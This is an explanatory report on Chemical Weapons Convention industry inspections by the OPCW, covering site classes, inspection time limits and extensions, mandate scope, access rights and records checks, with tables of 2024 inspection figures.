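# Time limits, mandate limits and unresolved questions in Chemical Weapons Convention industry inspections, and how narrowly visits to AI facilities should be scoped

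## Who inspects chemical plants, and what happens during a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that prohibits the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the treaty and checks that members comply. For many years its largest task was to watch governments destroy their declared stocks, and the United States finished destroying the last of these in July 2023. OPCW inspectors also visit chemical plants to check that nobody is using them to make weapons, and this work has no end date. By the end of August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

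### Why a weapons ban reaches ordinary factories

The Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon when someone makes or uses it to kill or injure through its toxicity, and it is lawful when it serves industry, farming, medicine or research. This holds even for chemicals not on the treaty's lists. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) applies the rule to epibatidine, a toxin that originally comes from a frog.

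Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers today use it in very large quantities to make polyurethane foams and polycarbonate plastics. Banning it would close down part of the plastics industry, but from outside the fence, a plant that makes phosgene for foam looks much like one that makes it for shells. The negotiators therefore left industrial production legal but required governments to report it and to let inspectors in to compare the report with the plant.

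Article VI of the Convention obliges each state to make that report, called a declaration, on its relevant chemicals and facilities every year. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates this duty. Companies supply the data, and a government office collects them and sends them to The Hague. In Britain that office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

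A declaration identifies the site, its owner and its address. For the more sensitive chemicals, it also gives the quantities the site handled in the past year and expects to handle in the next. For the least sensitive class of site, it gives only the number of plants, the broad product groups and a production range. Declarations do not describe how the factory works, so inspectors arrive knowing little about the processes inside. Not all declarations arrive on time; 76 of 102 states met the deadline for declaring past activities, according to the OPCW's annual report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

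### The people involved

The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, plans the inspections and employs the inspectors. Its Director-General signs the inspection mandate, which contains the written instructions for each visit. Two bodies of member states oversee the Secretariat. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members, sets the number of industry inspections through the annual budget. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, deals with questions of compliance between sessions of the Conference.

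Inspectors are full-time, technically qualified employees from countries that have joined the treaty. A team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if it will take and analyse samples. The team leader speaks for the team on site, signs its findings and answers for them to superiors in The Hague.

The inspected state is the country where the plant is located. It acts through its national authority, the government office that handles its duties under the Convention. In Britain this office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and in Singapore the customs service publishes the national authority's guidance. The national authority sends officials, called escorts, to accompany the inspectors. A British escort team normally consists of two officials from the department and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. India's national authority,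 NACWC, sends escort officers ahead of the inspectors to prepare the plant.

Escorts have duties to both the inspectors and the company. In the UK government's guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the British authority undertakes to satisfy all the inspectors' legitimate requirements, but also to protect the company's confidential information and keep the team within the boundaries of the Convention. These aims are compatible on most points, but when an inspector asks for something the company would rather not show, the same official has to pursue both aims.

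The company has no standing under the treaty. Its duties come from national law, which in Britain is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. A British firm can be prosecuted if it fails to keep adequate records or does not give inspectors sufficient access. But the state is responsible to the OPCW if a company refuses access. This is why officers of Singapore's national authority act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the company throughout the visit, as Singapore Customs explains in *Inspections*.

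### The classes of site

The treaty sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the warfare agents themselves, such as the nerve agent VX, which have little or no peaceful use. Only 28 declared facilities in the world work with them, under separate, stricter rules. The commercial sites open to routine inspection fall into three other classes.

A Schedule 2 site handles chemicals that could serve as weapons, or as ingredients for them, and have limited commercial uses. One example is thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is also a direct precursor of mustard gas. Inspectors may visit if at least one plant on the site produced, processed or consumed more than a threshold amount in any of the past three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next. The threshold is 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol and 10 kilograms for the most tightly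 controlled Schedule 2 chemical.

A Schedule 3 site makes chemicals, such as phosgene, that have served as weapons or precursors but that industry also needs in bulk. The threshold is 200 tonnes produced in the previous year or expected in the next. Only production counts, so a factory that buys phosgene to make plastic is not in this class, however much it uses.

The third class, the other chemical production facility, makes carbon-based chemicals that are not on any schedule. A typical example is formaldehyde, which is used in resins and glues. A site can be inspected if it synthesized more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. Inspectors visit these sites because of their equipment, since a versatile plant could make other chemicals. Declarations specifically identify plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements also found in nerve agents and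 mustard gas.

In all three classes, a "plant" is one relatively self-contained production area or building, together with what directly supports it, such as its storage area, control laboratory and waste treatment. A "plant site" is one or more plants under a single operational control, plus what they share, such as offices, warehouses, repair shops and research laboratories. If a site has eight production buildings and one of them makes thiodiglycol, that building is the declared plant, and everything inside the fence is the plant site. The thiodiglycol figures cover only that building, but the inspection mandate names the plant site, so inspectors may have reason to ask about the other seven buildings.

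### One visit, from notice to final report

Inspections follow much the same order everywhere. The details below are British practice, which the UK government explains to companies at length. Other national authorities may handle them somewhat differently.

The Technical Secretariat notifies the national authority at least 48 hours before the inspection team reaches a Schedule 2 site, and at least 120 hours before it reaches a site in either of the other two classes. The authority telephones the company at once, then confirms in writing who is coming, when, and what the inspection will focus on.

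The team lands at an airport the state has designated for the purpose. There the escorts receive the inspection mandate, check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. They must then bring the team to the site within 12 hours.

At the plant, a company representative briefs the inspectors on the site's layout, products, safety rules and declared activities. This is often their first real account of the site. They may then take a short guided tour to orient themselves. Next, the team presents its inspection plan, in writing or orally, which lists the areas it wants to see and in what order. The escorts and the company discuss the plan and agree to it, and all sides can amend it later.

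The physical inspection follows and is limited to about a day at most sites and up to four days at Schedule 2 sites. The inspectors walk through the declared plant and usually ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, workshops, waste treatment, medical rooms and fire stations, and sometimes disused buildings. Company staff explain what happens in each place and operate any equipment, which the inspectors do not touch. A few visits include chemical analysis of samples, as six industry inspections did in 2024.

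After the walk, the inspectors compare the declaration with records such as production logs, stock counts, invoices and delivery notes. For scheduled chemicals, they draw up a mass balance to check that what the site held, bought and made matches what it used, sold, lost and still has in store. At an "other chemical production facility", they check the total quantity of declared chemicals that the site made in the previous year.

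The team writes its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing these activities. The escorts and the company read a draft, point out errors or sensitive business information, and may suggest changes. The team leader then signs for the OPCW, and the national authority countersigns for the state. The escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent, then accompany them back to the airport.

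In The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with superiors and may still change the text. The final report usually reaches the national authority within two weeks, and both the authority and the company can comment on it. If nothing is pending, the report goes to the Director-General within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The report records, under defined headings, the questions that the team could not settle on site.

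### How many sites, and how many visits

At the end of 2024, governments had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were large enough for inspection. The OPCW inspected 200 that year.

| Class | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 sites | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 sites | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
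| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

Excluding the Schedule 1 facilities leaves 189 visits for 5,044 commercial sites. Inspection effort clearly depends on the chemicals involved. At the 2024 rate, inspecting all Schedule 2 sites once would take five to six years, while inspecting all the other chemical production facilities once would take more than thirty. A Schedule 2 visit also took more than twice as much labour, averaging about 18 inspector days against about 8. Individual sites are not inspected at fixed intervals, because an algorithm selects them based on the risk that their declaration data suggest and when they were last inspected. The British authority reports that its Schedule 2 sites are visited every three to four years, but that it cannot tell companies how often to expect visits to sites in the other two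 classes.

From 2015 to 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and had only partly recovered by 2024. The UK wants to return to 241 a year, according to its government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

All of these were routine visits. Selection does not imply suspicion, and Singapore Customs assures companies that the inspections are cooperative and not investigative. A member state that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at any site there, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection.

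No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the OPCW reviewed the matter in October 2025, so experience with industry inspections comes from sites that governments had declared. Even grave accusations have not led to a request so far. In March 2026 the Director-General called the allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but the OPCW was leaving them to dialogue between the states involved, monitored by the Executive Council. The Director-General added that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such cases.

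## How long an inspection may last

The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention limits how long inspectors may stay at a commercial chemical plant. They may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site (Part VII, paragraph 29), and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site (Part VIII, paragraph 24) or other chemical production facility (Part IX, paragraph 20). The 24-hour limit applied to 147 of the 189 commercial inspections in 2024.

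| Type of inspection | Rule in the Verification Annex | Longest period | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facility | Part VI, paragraphs 23 and 30 | No fixed limit | Arrival at the site |
| Schedule 2 site | Part VII, paragraph 29 | 96 hours | Arrival at the site |
| Schedule 3 site | Part VIII, paragraph 24 | 24 hours | Arrival at the site |
| Other chemical production facility | Part IX, paragraph 20 | 24 hours | Arrival at the site |
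| Challenge inspection | Part X, paragraph 57 | 84 hours | Access to the site |

At Schedule 1 facilities, which handle the warfare agents themselves, the length of an inspection depends on risk, which the Secretariat has to judge from the chemicals, the characteristics of the facility and the work done there. At Schedule 2 sites, the treaty bases the frequency and intensity of inspections on risk, but not their length. The open-ended rule is easier to accept at Schedule 1 facilities because there are only 28 of them and many are tiny. The main type may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. Each facility also has a written agreement with the OPCW on inspection procedures, and monitoring instruments can stay in place after the inspectors leave.

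### When the clock starts and stops

The period of a routine inspection runs from the team's arrival at the site until its departure, excluding the briefings before and after the verification work (*Annex on Implementation and Verification*, Part I, paragraph 23, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists).

The company's opening briefing should take no longer than necessary and may not exceed three hours (Part II, paragraph 37). The UK government says one hour is usually enough. The 24 hours for the debriefing and preliminary findings start after the inspection ends (Part II, paragraph 60). India's NACWC likewise tells companies that the 96 and 24 hours exclude report writing. The briefing, inspection and debriefing together may keep inspectors on the premises for up to 51 hours at a company in the 24-hour classes, and up to 123 hours at a company with a Schedule 2 site.

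Some activities are hard to classify. The definition excludes only briefings, so on a strict reading the short guided tour and unpacking the equipment after the briefing both count as inspection time. It makes no exception for nights or meals either. A team could reasonably treat the tour as part of the briefing, and at most sites nobody would object.

The clock for a challenge inspection starts later, when the inspected state gives the team access. The state may first dispute the boundary of the area that the inspectors want to see. That dispute can last 72 hours after the team reaches the location, and the state need not let the team inside until 108 hours after it landed in the country. If the clock ran from arrival at the location, a state could use up 72 of the 84 hours on the dispute. The negotiators prevented this for challenge inspections but not for routine ones, presumably because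 a declared site has a known boundary and its government has already accepted that inspectors will come.

### What the hours amount to at a working plant

The treaty's time limits are in elapsed hours, but inspectors rarely work through the night. The UK government tells companies that inspectors could ask to work around the clock, but that in practice they keep to the site's normal working hours as far as possible. They also need company staff on hand. Keeping to working hours leaves most of the team's nominal time unused.

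If a site is open from 09:00 to 17:00 and the team arrives at 09:00 on Monday for a one-hour briefing, the clock starts at 10:00 and runs out at 10:00 on Tuesday. The site is open for seven of those hours on Monday and one on Tuesday, for a total of eight working hours. A longer briefing would not change the total, because the time lost on Monday would be regained on Tuesday morning. At a Schedule 2 site, the clock would run until 10:00 on Friday and include 32 working hours.

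A team of three therefore has 24 inspector-hours under the shorter limit and 96 under the longer one. (These totals equal the treaty's limits in hours only because each of the three inspectors works a third of the day.) Working around the clock would give the same team 72 and 288. A 24-hour inspection that started at noon on a Friday would include only five working hours if the plant closed for the weekend, so the Secretariat has good reason to begin such visits early in the week.

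A challenge inspection, which follows an accusation, is limited to 84 hours, while a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 site can last 96. The shorter limit can still allow more inspection, because companies can expect a challenge inspection to have a larger team working around the clock. Inspectors working in shifts for 84 hours get more than two and a half times as much inspection time as they would by keeping office hours over a 96-hour period.

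Eight hours is not long to inspect an "other chemical production facility". The team has to walk through the declared plants, look at laboratories, stores and waste treatment, and check the year's total production against the company's records. If the records take three hours, five are left for everything else. British guidance lists one option for big or complex sites, where a large team can split into two groups and check the records while touring the site.

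A delay also takes up a larger share of the inspection under the shorter limit. If the only employee who can open the production database is away for two hours, a team at a 24-hour site loses a quarter of its working time with the records or has to rearrange its day. At a Schedule 2 site, the same absence takes up a sixteenth of the team's working time. Most such delays are innocent. Plant managers have other duties, and according to British guidance, the order of the visit may change if some of them are free only at certain times.

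### Asking for more time

A team that is running short of time can ask for an extension. Paragraph 59 of Part II allows one "by agreement with the representative of the inspected State Party", and the paragraphs that set the 96-hour and 24-hour limits repeat the condition. The representative is an official on site, so the two sides can agree within minutes without consulting The Hague. The treaty gives the company no say, although in practice an escort would want to know whether the company's staff could stay.

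The rule sets no maximum length for an extension and lists no grounds for one. It does not require the state to explain a refusal, and the team cannot appeal. If the state refuses, the inspectors stop when the period ends. They can still clear up ambiguities at the debriefing, where a missing invoice that turned up the next morning may settle a question. But the debriefing is a meeting about findings and gives them no right to go back and inspect another building.

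It is unclear how often teams ask for more time or how often states refuse. The template for inspection findings has a place to record extensions requested and granted, but the reports are confidential. The OPCW publishes a yearly table of inspections that lists the number of visits, sites and inspector days, but not extensions. A low number of extensions would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that teams usually finish in time, or that they have learned to plan for the hours they have and write down whatever is unresolved.

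A government with nothing to hide has a practical reason to agree to an extension. An extra afternoon takes up some of the company's staff time, but an unanswered question goes into the report, and officials can spend months dealing with it. A government that is hiding something would probably rather leave the question open than risk what inspectors might find in the extra hours. The consent rule therefore works least well at the sites where extra time matters most.

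The treaty has several other rules against delay. The state must admit the team immediately and bring it to the site within the 12-hour limit. Its escorts may accompany the inspectors but must not slow them down, and it must provide clarifications during the inspection. However, the general rules of verification do not provide for pausing the time limit when the state breaks one of these rules, or for adding the lost hours at the end. The team can describe the state's cooperation in its report, but it can recover the time only if the state that caused the delay agrees.

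Investigations of alleged chemical weapons use follow a different rule. If inspectors cannot safely reach a relevant area, paragraph 20 of Part XI extends the inspection period until they have gained access and finished their mission. The paragraph does not mention the consent of the state concerned. The treaty's drafters reserved this kind of extension for cases where someone may already have used a chemical weapon.

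### How much labour the inspections take

Inspector days give a rough idea of how these limits work in practice. The OPCW reports total inspector days for each class of site, and dividing each total by the number of inspections gives an average per inspection. The last column shows how many days each inspector would have spent if every team had three members, an assumption made for illustration.

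| Class | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector days | Average per inspection | Days each, for a team of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | 11 | 229 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| Schedule 2 sites | 42 | 755 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| Schedule 3 sites | 10 | 98 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 | 2.8 |

The table in the annual report does not define an inspector day. Six days is longer than 96 hours and 2.8 days is longer than 24 hours, so the figures must include some time for briefing, report writing or travel as well as the inspection period, unless the teams had considerably more than three inspectors.

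The average numbers of inspector days are consistent with the OPCW counting calendar days on site. In the example above, the three-person team at the Schedule 2 site could arrive on Monday, finish inspecting on Friday morning and complete its debriefing on Saturday morning. That would be six calendar days on site, or 18 inspector days. At a 24-hour site, the same sequence would end on Wednesday and take nine inspector days. The actual averages were 18.0 for Schedule 2 sites, 9.8 for Schedule 3 sites and 8.3 for the other facilities. If the OPCW does count this way, typical teams use nearly all the time they have.

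We cannot tell from these averages whether the limits regularly cut inspections short. If the count includes travel days, the teams spent less time on site than the averages suggest. Team size also varies, and four people would reach 18 inspector days in four and a half days. Some teams do finish early, and the British government tells companies that a thorough opening briefing may shorten the inspection.

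Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit, and in principle the team could stay as long as the risk justified. Yet an inspection took about 21 inspector days, only three more than a Schedule 2 inspection. The comparison is imperfect, since Schedule 1 facilities are often small and the inspectors know them well, but the lack of a limit has not led to indefinite visits. The Secretariat's fixed budget and the need to inspect other sites also restrain it.

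### The limits in the 1992 drafts

Negotiators wrote the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum of states in Geneva, and settled the hour limits before the talks ended. The Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 22 June, already sets limits of 96 hours for Schedule 2 sites and 24 hours for each of the other two classes. The limits appear in the same numbered paragraphs as in today's treaty, with the same sentence about extensions. The draft also contains the risk-based rule for Schedule 1 facilities.

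A revised draft from the Conference on Disarmament, dated 10 August 1992, leaves all of this unchanged. The hours were probably no longer controversial by then, since the drafters were still changing other provisions in the same Parts that summer. Between June and August they added rules on trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and changed the production ranges that companies report for Schedule 3 chemicals. In June, the inspection team and the inspected state could decide together that a Schedule 2 site needed no agreement on inspection procedures. By August, the Technical Secretariat had replaced the inspection team in that decision.

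Neither draft gives a reason for the figures, since both are treaty language without commentary, and the final text doesn't give one either. Short visits help satisfy two of the surrounding rules, which may partly explain the limits. Inspectors must cause as little inconvenience to the state and disturbance to the plant as possible, and the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work.

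The 96-hour and 24-hour limits also roughly match the amount of checking the treaty requires. At Schedule 2 sites, the team has to verify that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals, and the treaty provides for access to records and sampling as a matter of course. At the other sites, sampling is optional and the team sees records only if both sides agree that this would help. It makes sense to allow more time for the larger task, but that doesn't explain why the negotiators settled on four days and one day instead of, say, three and two.

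### Arguments for and against a fixed limit

The best argument for the limits is that short visits let inspectors reach more sites. The 137 visits to other chemical production facilities in 2024 took 1,141 inspector days. At the Schedule 2 average of 18 inspector days per visit, the same labour would have covered only about 63 visits. More than 4,400 such facilities are open to inspection, and reaching more of them makes it harder for any one company to assume that it will not be inspected.

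The treaty also limits the number of visits, so the host can predict the burden. No commercial site can receive more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities combined, a state's annual maximum is three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those classes, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such sites therefore faces at most eight visits, or 192 hours of inspection, in a year. No state faces more than 480 hours unless it agrees to extensions. A government can accept inspections more easily when it can tell its industry the worst case in advance.

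Protecting trade secrets is a weaker argument for time limits. Inspectors who stay longer generally see more, and some of it may be commercially valuable, but what they see matters more than how long they stay. An experienced chemist can learn a good deal from one glance at a control panel, while a week in a warehouse may reveal nothing of interest to a competitor. Companies can also protect secrets more directly, for example by covering equipment. A time limit mainly helps prevent inspectors from learning secrets gradually, such as by reading through years of batch records.

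Fixed hours also give states a kind of equal treatment. A government cannot complain that the Secretariat singled it out for an unusually long visit, and the Secretariat does not have to justify the length of each inspection to a state that may take offence. But inspectors can examine a large site less thoroughly than a small one, because a site with ten production buildings gets the same 24 hours as a site with one. If the team at the larger site has five working hours left after checking the records, it can spend half an hour on each building, including the walk between them.

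The Secretariat can partly compensate for a large site by sending more inspectors, because the treaty limits only how long the inspection lasts. Six people in two or three groups can cover much more ground than two people together. But every group needs a guide from the company, and the state will want an escort with each one. Sending more inspectors also means fewer visits elsewhere, which offsets some of the saving that justified the short limit.

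A fixed time limit suits inspections that rely on observation and paperwork better than those that depend on laboratory results. Company or government representatives usually take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the team then analyses them on site with its own approved equipment where possible. This work counts towards the time limit, as do the tour and the records check. Analysis is rare in practice, but under the 24-hour limit it can easily crowd out other work. If samples are sent abroad, their analysis does not count towards the limit, but at least two designated laboratories must examine them, and at sites in the 24-hour classes the inspected state has to agree first.

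The most serious objection is that a host that benefits from delay can use up time without refusing anything. It can hold a long discussion about safety clothing, send for a manager from another town, or produce records in an inconvenient order, and each step may look reasonable by itself. Four half-hour delays would consume a quarter of the working time at a 24-hour site. The team could note poor cooperation, but it would struggle to show that the delays were deliberate, and it would need the host's consent to make up the time.

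Somewhat longer limits would not fix this, because the fault is in how the clock runs. Stopping the clock while the team waits for something the host has to provide would largely remove the incentive to delay. The burden on an honest company would still be limited, since the inspectors would get no more working time than the treaty already allows. The two sides would sometimes disagree about who had caused a delay, so a team leader would need authority to decide, or at least to log the disputed minutes. Starting the clock when the team gains access, as in a challenge inspection, is simpler and needs no such judgement, but it protects the team only against delays before access.

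## What the mandate lets inspectors see and ask

An inspection team may carry out only the tasks in its mandate, however much time it has. Paragraph 39 of Part II of the Verification Annex requires the team to observe the mandate strictly and "refrain from activities going beyond this mandate" (copy at the Federation of American Scientists, or FAS). The Director-General issues the mandate, and the treaty gives the inspected state no part in drafting it. But the Director-General cannot use the mandate to give inspectors new powers, because the team must also comply with the Convention and any agreement on procedures at that site.

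A mandate is a short document. According to the UK government, it names the inspected state, the plant site and its location, the airport of arrival and the inspectors. It also gives the type and aims of the inspection, any special instructions, and a reference to the list of approved equipment. Most of this is administrative. The site and the aims matter most during the visit, because they determine where the inspectors may go and what they may reasonably ask.

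The mandate also limits the report. Paragraph 62 allows the inspectors to include only facts relevant to compliance, "as provided for under the inspection mandate". The OPCW's template for other chemical production facilities has a heading for the mandated aims. Under it, the team enters declared and verified details side by side, such as the owner, address, product groups, production range and number of plants. It then writes a conclusion on Schedule 1 chemicals. Because a skipped aim would leave a visible blank, the mandate also serves as a list of tasks.

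### The aims for each class of site

The treaty sets different aims for inspections at the three classes of commercial site (Part VII, paragraph 15; Part VIII, paragraph 17; and Part IX, paragraph 14).

| Aim | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site | Other chemical production facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities match the declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, especially no production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
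| No diversion of declared chemicals to prohibited uses | Yes | No | No |
| Activities comply with the Convention in general | Yes | No | No |

Official guides sometimes blur these differences. The UK government describes non-diversion as a general aim of mandates. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the Indian National Authority's training manual for escorts, omits non-diversion from its text on the two lower-risk classes but includes it for them in a table. The American rules follow the treaty. They appear in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that hosts inspections.

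The missing aim of checking for diversion matters most for Schedule 3 chemicals, some of which can be used as weapons without further processing. Suppose a site makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year. Its declaration gives only a range, here 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so it would still be correct if 50 tonnes disappeared. The declaration also states why the site makes the chemical, so inspectors can check that phosgene declared for foam goes into foam, which comes close to checking for diversion. In Britain the team also draws up a mass balance at Schedule 3 sites, which could reveal the missing 50 tonnes if the plant measures its losses accurately enough to detect a gap of 1 per cent.

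A poison on none of the schedules is a harder case. A factory that makes thousands of tonnes of formaldehyde, plus a few kilograms of an unlisted toxin for use as a weapon, violates the Convention. But its declaration may be accurate, and it has no Schedule 1 chemicals, so it could pass an inspection on both aims for its class. Sampling would probably not help, since the treaty provides for it to check for undeclared *scheduled* chemicals. Inspectors who happened to notice the toxin could ask about it and argue that it was relevant to compliance. They would have a stronger case at a Schedule 2 site, where compliance with the Convention in general is one of the aims.

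### Where inspectors may go

In all three classes, the inspection focuses on the declared plant. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, the treaty lists areas inspectors may examine, including the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes to and from the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. The list covers only the outside of the vessels themselves. Part IX, on other chemical production facilities, has no such list, but it expressly gives the state a right to manage access even to the declared plants, for instance by covering equipment. The negotiators may have thought that companies making unscheduled chemicals had the strongest claim to keep their processes secret.

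The rules differ more once the inspectors want to leave the declared plant.

| | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site | Other chemical production facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other parts of the site | Access "shall be granted" | Extent of access "shall be agreed" | Extent of access "shall be agreed" |
| Records | State provides them "as appropriate" | Only if both sides agree that they will help | Only if both sides agree that they will help |
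| Facility agreement with the OPCW on procedures at the site | Yes, unless the state and the Secretariat agree to do without | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |

At the site with eight production buildings, one of which makes thiodiglycol, inspectors notice unlabelled drums outside another building and ask to go in. Because this is a Schedule 2 site, paragraph 25 of Part VII requires the state to grant access, in line with its duty to clear up ambiguities. The facility agreement governs how the team enters. If there is none, managed access rules apply, so the company can still cover sensitive equipment.

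If the declared building made phosgene or formaldehyde instead, the team and the escorts would have to agree on how far the inspectors could go. Part VIII, paragraph 20, as the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website reproduces it, can be read two ways. A state could argue that agreeing on the "extent" of access includes agreeing on none. The inspectors could answer that the paragraph implies some access and that only the amount has to be agreed. The second reading fits the words better, but that doesn't help the inspectors if their hosts insist on the first.

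If the inspectors and the state fail to agree, the state must still provide whatever clarification is necessary to remove the ambiguity, under paragraph 51 of Part II. For example, it could bring out a drum, show delivery papers or let one inspector look in from the doorway. If the question stays open, the inspectors can require a photograph of the building or object, which doesn't prove much if the building is closed but records what the team wanted to see.

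Some national authorities offer more access than the treaty demands. The UK government tells companies to give inspectors full access to the areas they wish to visit, subject to confidentiality, and warns that this may mean unlocking buildings or showing decommissioned plants. India's National Authority tells escorts to settle access requests by mutual agreement, with the company's confidentiality concerns in mind, and describes inspections of other chemical production facilities as usually "in the nature of a site tour". BIS allows inspectors into other parts of a site to clarify an ambiguity, whatever the class of facility.

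The general rules give inspectors a right to see records, but paragraph 66 of Part II lets the specific rules for each type of inspection override them where the two differ, as the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains. Under paragraph 18 of Part IX, reproduced on the US government's treaty website, inspectors at other chemical production facilities therefore see records only by agreement. The United States has in effect agreed in advance, because BIS requires companies in every class to show the documents behind their declarations. In India, the escorts negotiate over records during the visit. Inspectors may therefore confirm the same kind of declaration on quite different evidence in different countries.

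The host's consent thus matters more in the two classes that receive most of the commercial inspections. Relying on consent is reasonable for checking a declaration, since a state that wants the OPCW to confirm its figures has good reason to show the records, but it is less suited to ruling out secret production of Schedule 1 chemicals, which is an aim in every class. Anyone making a nerve agent would have reason to avoid the building that the government had declared. The OPCW inspects other chemical production facilities because their equipment could make other things, yet the host has more say there than in any other class over which equipment the team sees.

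The UK government warns companies that inspectors may record an uncertainty if they do not get enough access to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. A state can therefore limit what inspectors learn by refusing access, but it cannot make them report that everything was in order. The prospect of a recorded uncertainty, like a request for more time, puts more pressure on honest governments than on those with something to hide.

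The inspectors' right of access ends at the boundary of the plant site, which covers only plants under one operational control. If two unrelated companies share an industrial park, a team with a mandate for one cannot enter the other's buildings. The team also cannot visit a customer who has bought thiodiglycol, but it can trace the chemical through records. The UK government advises Schedule 2 companies to have ready their sales records and a list of products made elsewhere with the chemical. The OPCW would need a separate inspection to enter the customer's premises, either a routine one if the site is declared or a challenge inspection.

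### How far back the records go

In Britain, inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check what the state declared for each of the last three full years, and they also look at the current year's records up to the day of their visit. They can go back further by agreement. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, they check the previous calendar year and the current year to date. For an inspection on 1 June 2026, the Schedule 2 records would start in January 2023 and cover 41 months, while records at the other two types of site would start in January 2025 and cover 17 months.

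These periods match the ones that decide whether a site is open to inspection, and probably come from them. The treaty's inspection rules do not set them. BIS sets the same minimum for all classes. A company must produce records going back to the start of the previous calendar year, and any other documents it used for its declarations.

The share of a site's history that inspectors can check depends on the look-back period and the time between visits. At the 2024 rate, an average Schedule 2 site would wait about five and a half years between inspections. If each inspection covered the previous three to four years, as in British practice, inspectors could check nearly two-thirds of the site's history. At British Schedule 2 sites, which inspectors visit every three to four years, the same look-back period would leave almost no gap.

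An average "other chemical production facility" would be inspected about once every 32 years, and each visit would cover one to two years of records, so inspectors would see records for about one year in twenty. If the plant had made something illicit three years before a visit and then cleaned up, the records the team checked would not include it. A longer look-back would close some of this gap without more inspections, but a team could not check ten years of production in one working day. It could instead check a few older months chosen at random, which would at least give companies a reason to keep their old records accurate.

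### What inspectors may do themselves

Inspectors watch, ask questions and compare, but company staff do almost everything else. Paragraph 40 of Part II prohibits the team from operating any facility. If inspectors think they need to see a pump running or a tank emptied, they ask the company's representative, who must do it "to the extent possible". Company or government staff also take any photographs, but the inspectors decide whether each one shows what they asked for and can have it retaken if it does not.

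These rules probably exist mainly for safety. An inspector who has been at a plant for three hours should not be opening its valves, and if something went wrong, it would be hard to say who was responsible. But the rules also make inspectors depend on the people they are checking. An operator can demonstrate a process on the one day it runs as declared, or say that a certain test is impossible that afternoon. Experienced inspectors can often tell when a technical excuse is weak, but they cannot operate the equipment themselves.

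Staff interviews are similarly limited. Inspectors may question any employee, but only with government representatives present. This protects the employee from misunderstandings and the company from accidental disclosures. It also means an employee who knew about illegal production would have to reveal it in front of an official of the state that was hiding it.

### Who decides what is relevant

Part II is least clear about who decides which information the inspectors need. Paragraph 45 gives them "unimpeded access" to the site and lets them choose the items to inspect. Paragraph 47 gives them a right to documents and records "they deem relevant". But under paragraph 46 they may request only information necessary for the inspection, and the state may object to questions it considers irrelevant. A separate procedure covers disputed questions.

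These rules are compatible if the inspectors make the initial judgement of relevance and must tie it to an aim in the mandate. "They deem relevant" would then mean that the team need not prove a record's value before opening it, and "necessary" would bar the team from collecting information out of general curiosity. Paragraph 45 also makes the right of access subject to the rest of the Convention, so "unimpeded" does not override the limits for each class of site. At Schedule 2 sites, paragraph 26 of Part VII ties access to records to showing that nobody has diverted the chemical and that production matches the declaration.

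A sales invoice for thiodiglycol, for example, normally lists the buyer, quantity, date and price. Inspectors need the first three to find out where the chemical went, and the company can reasonably cover the price. But the price could occasionally matter too, because a buyer who paid five times the market rate may have had an unusual reason to want the chemical. An inspector who asked to see the price would have to explain why, which would reveal the suspicion.

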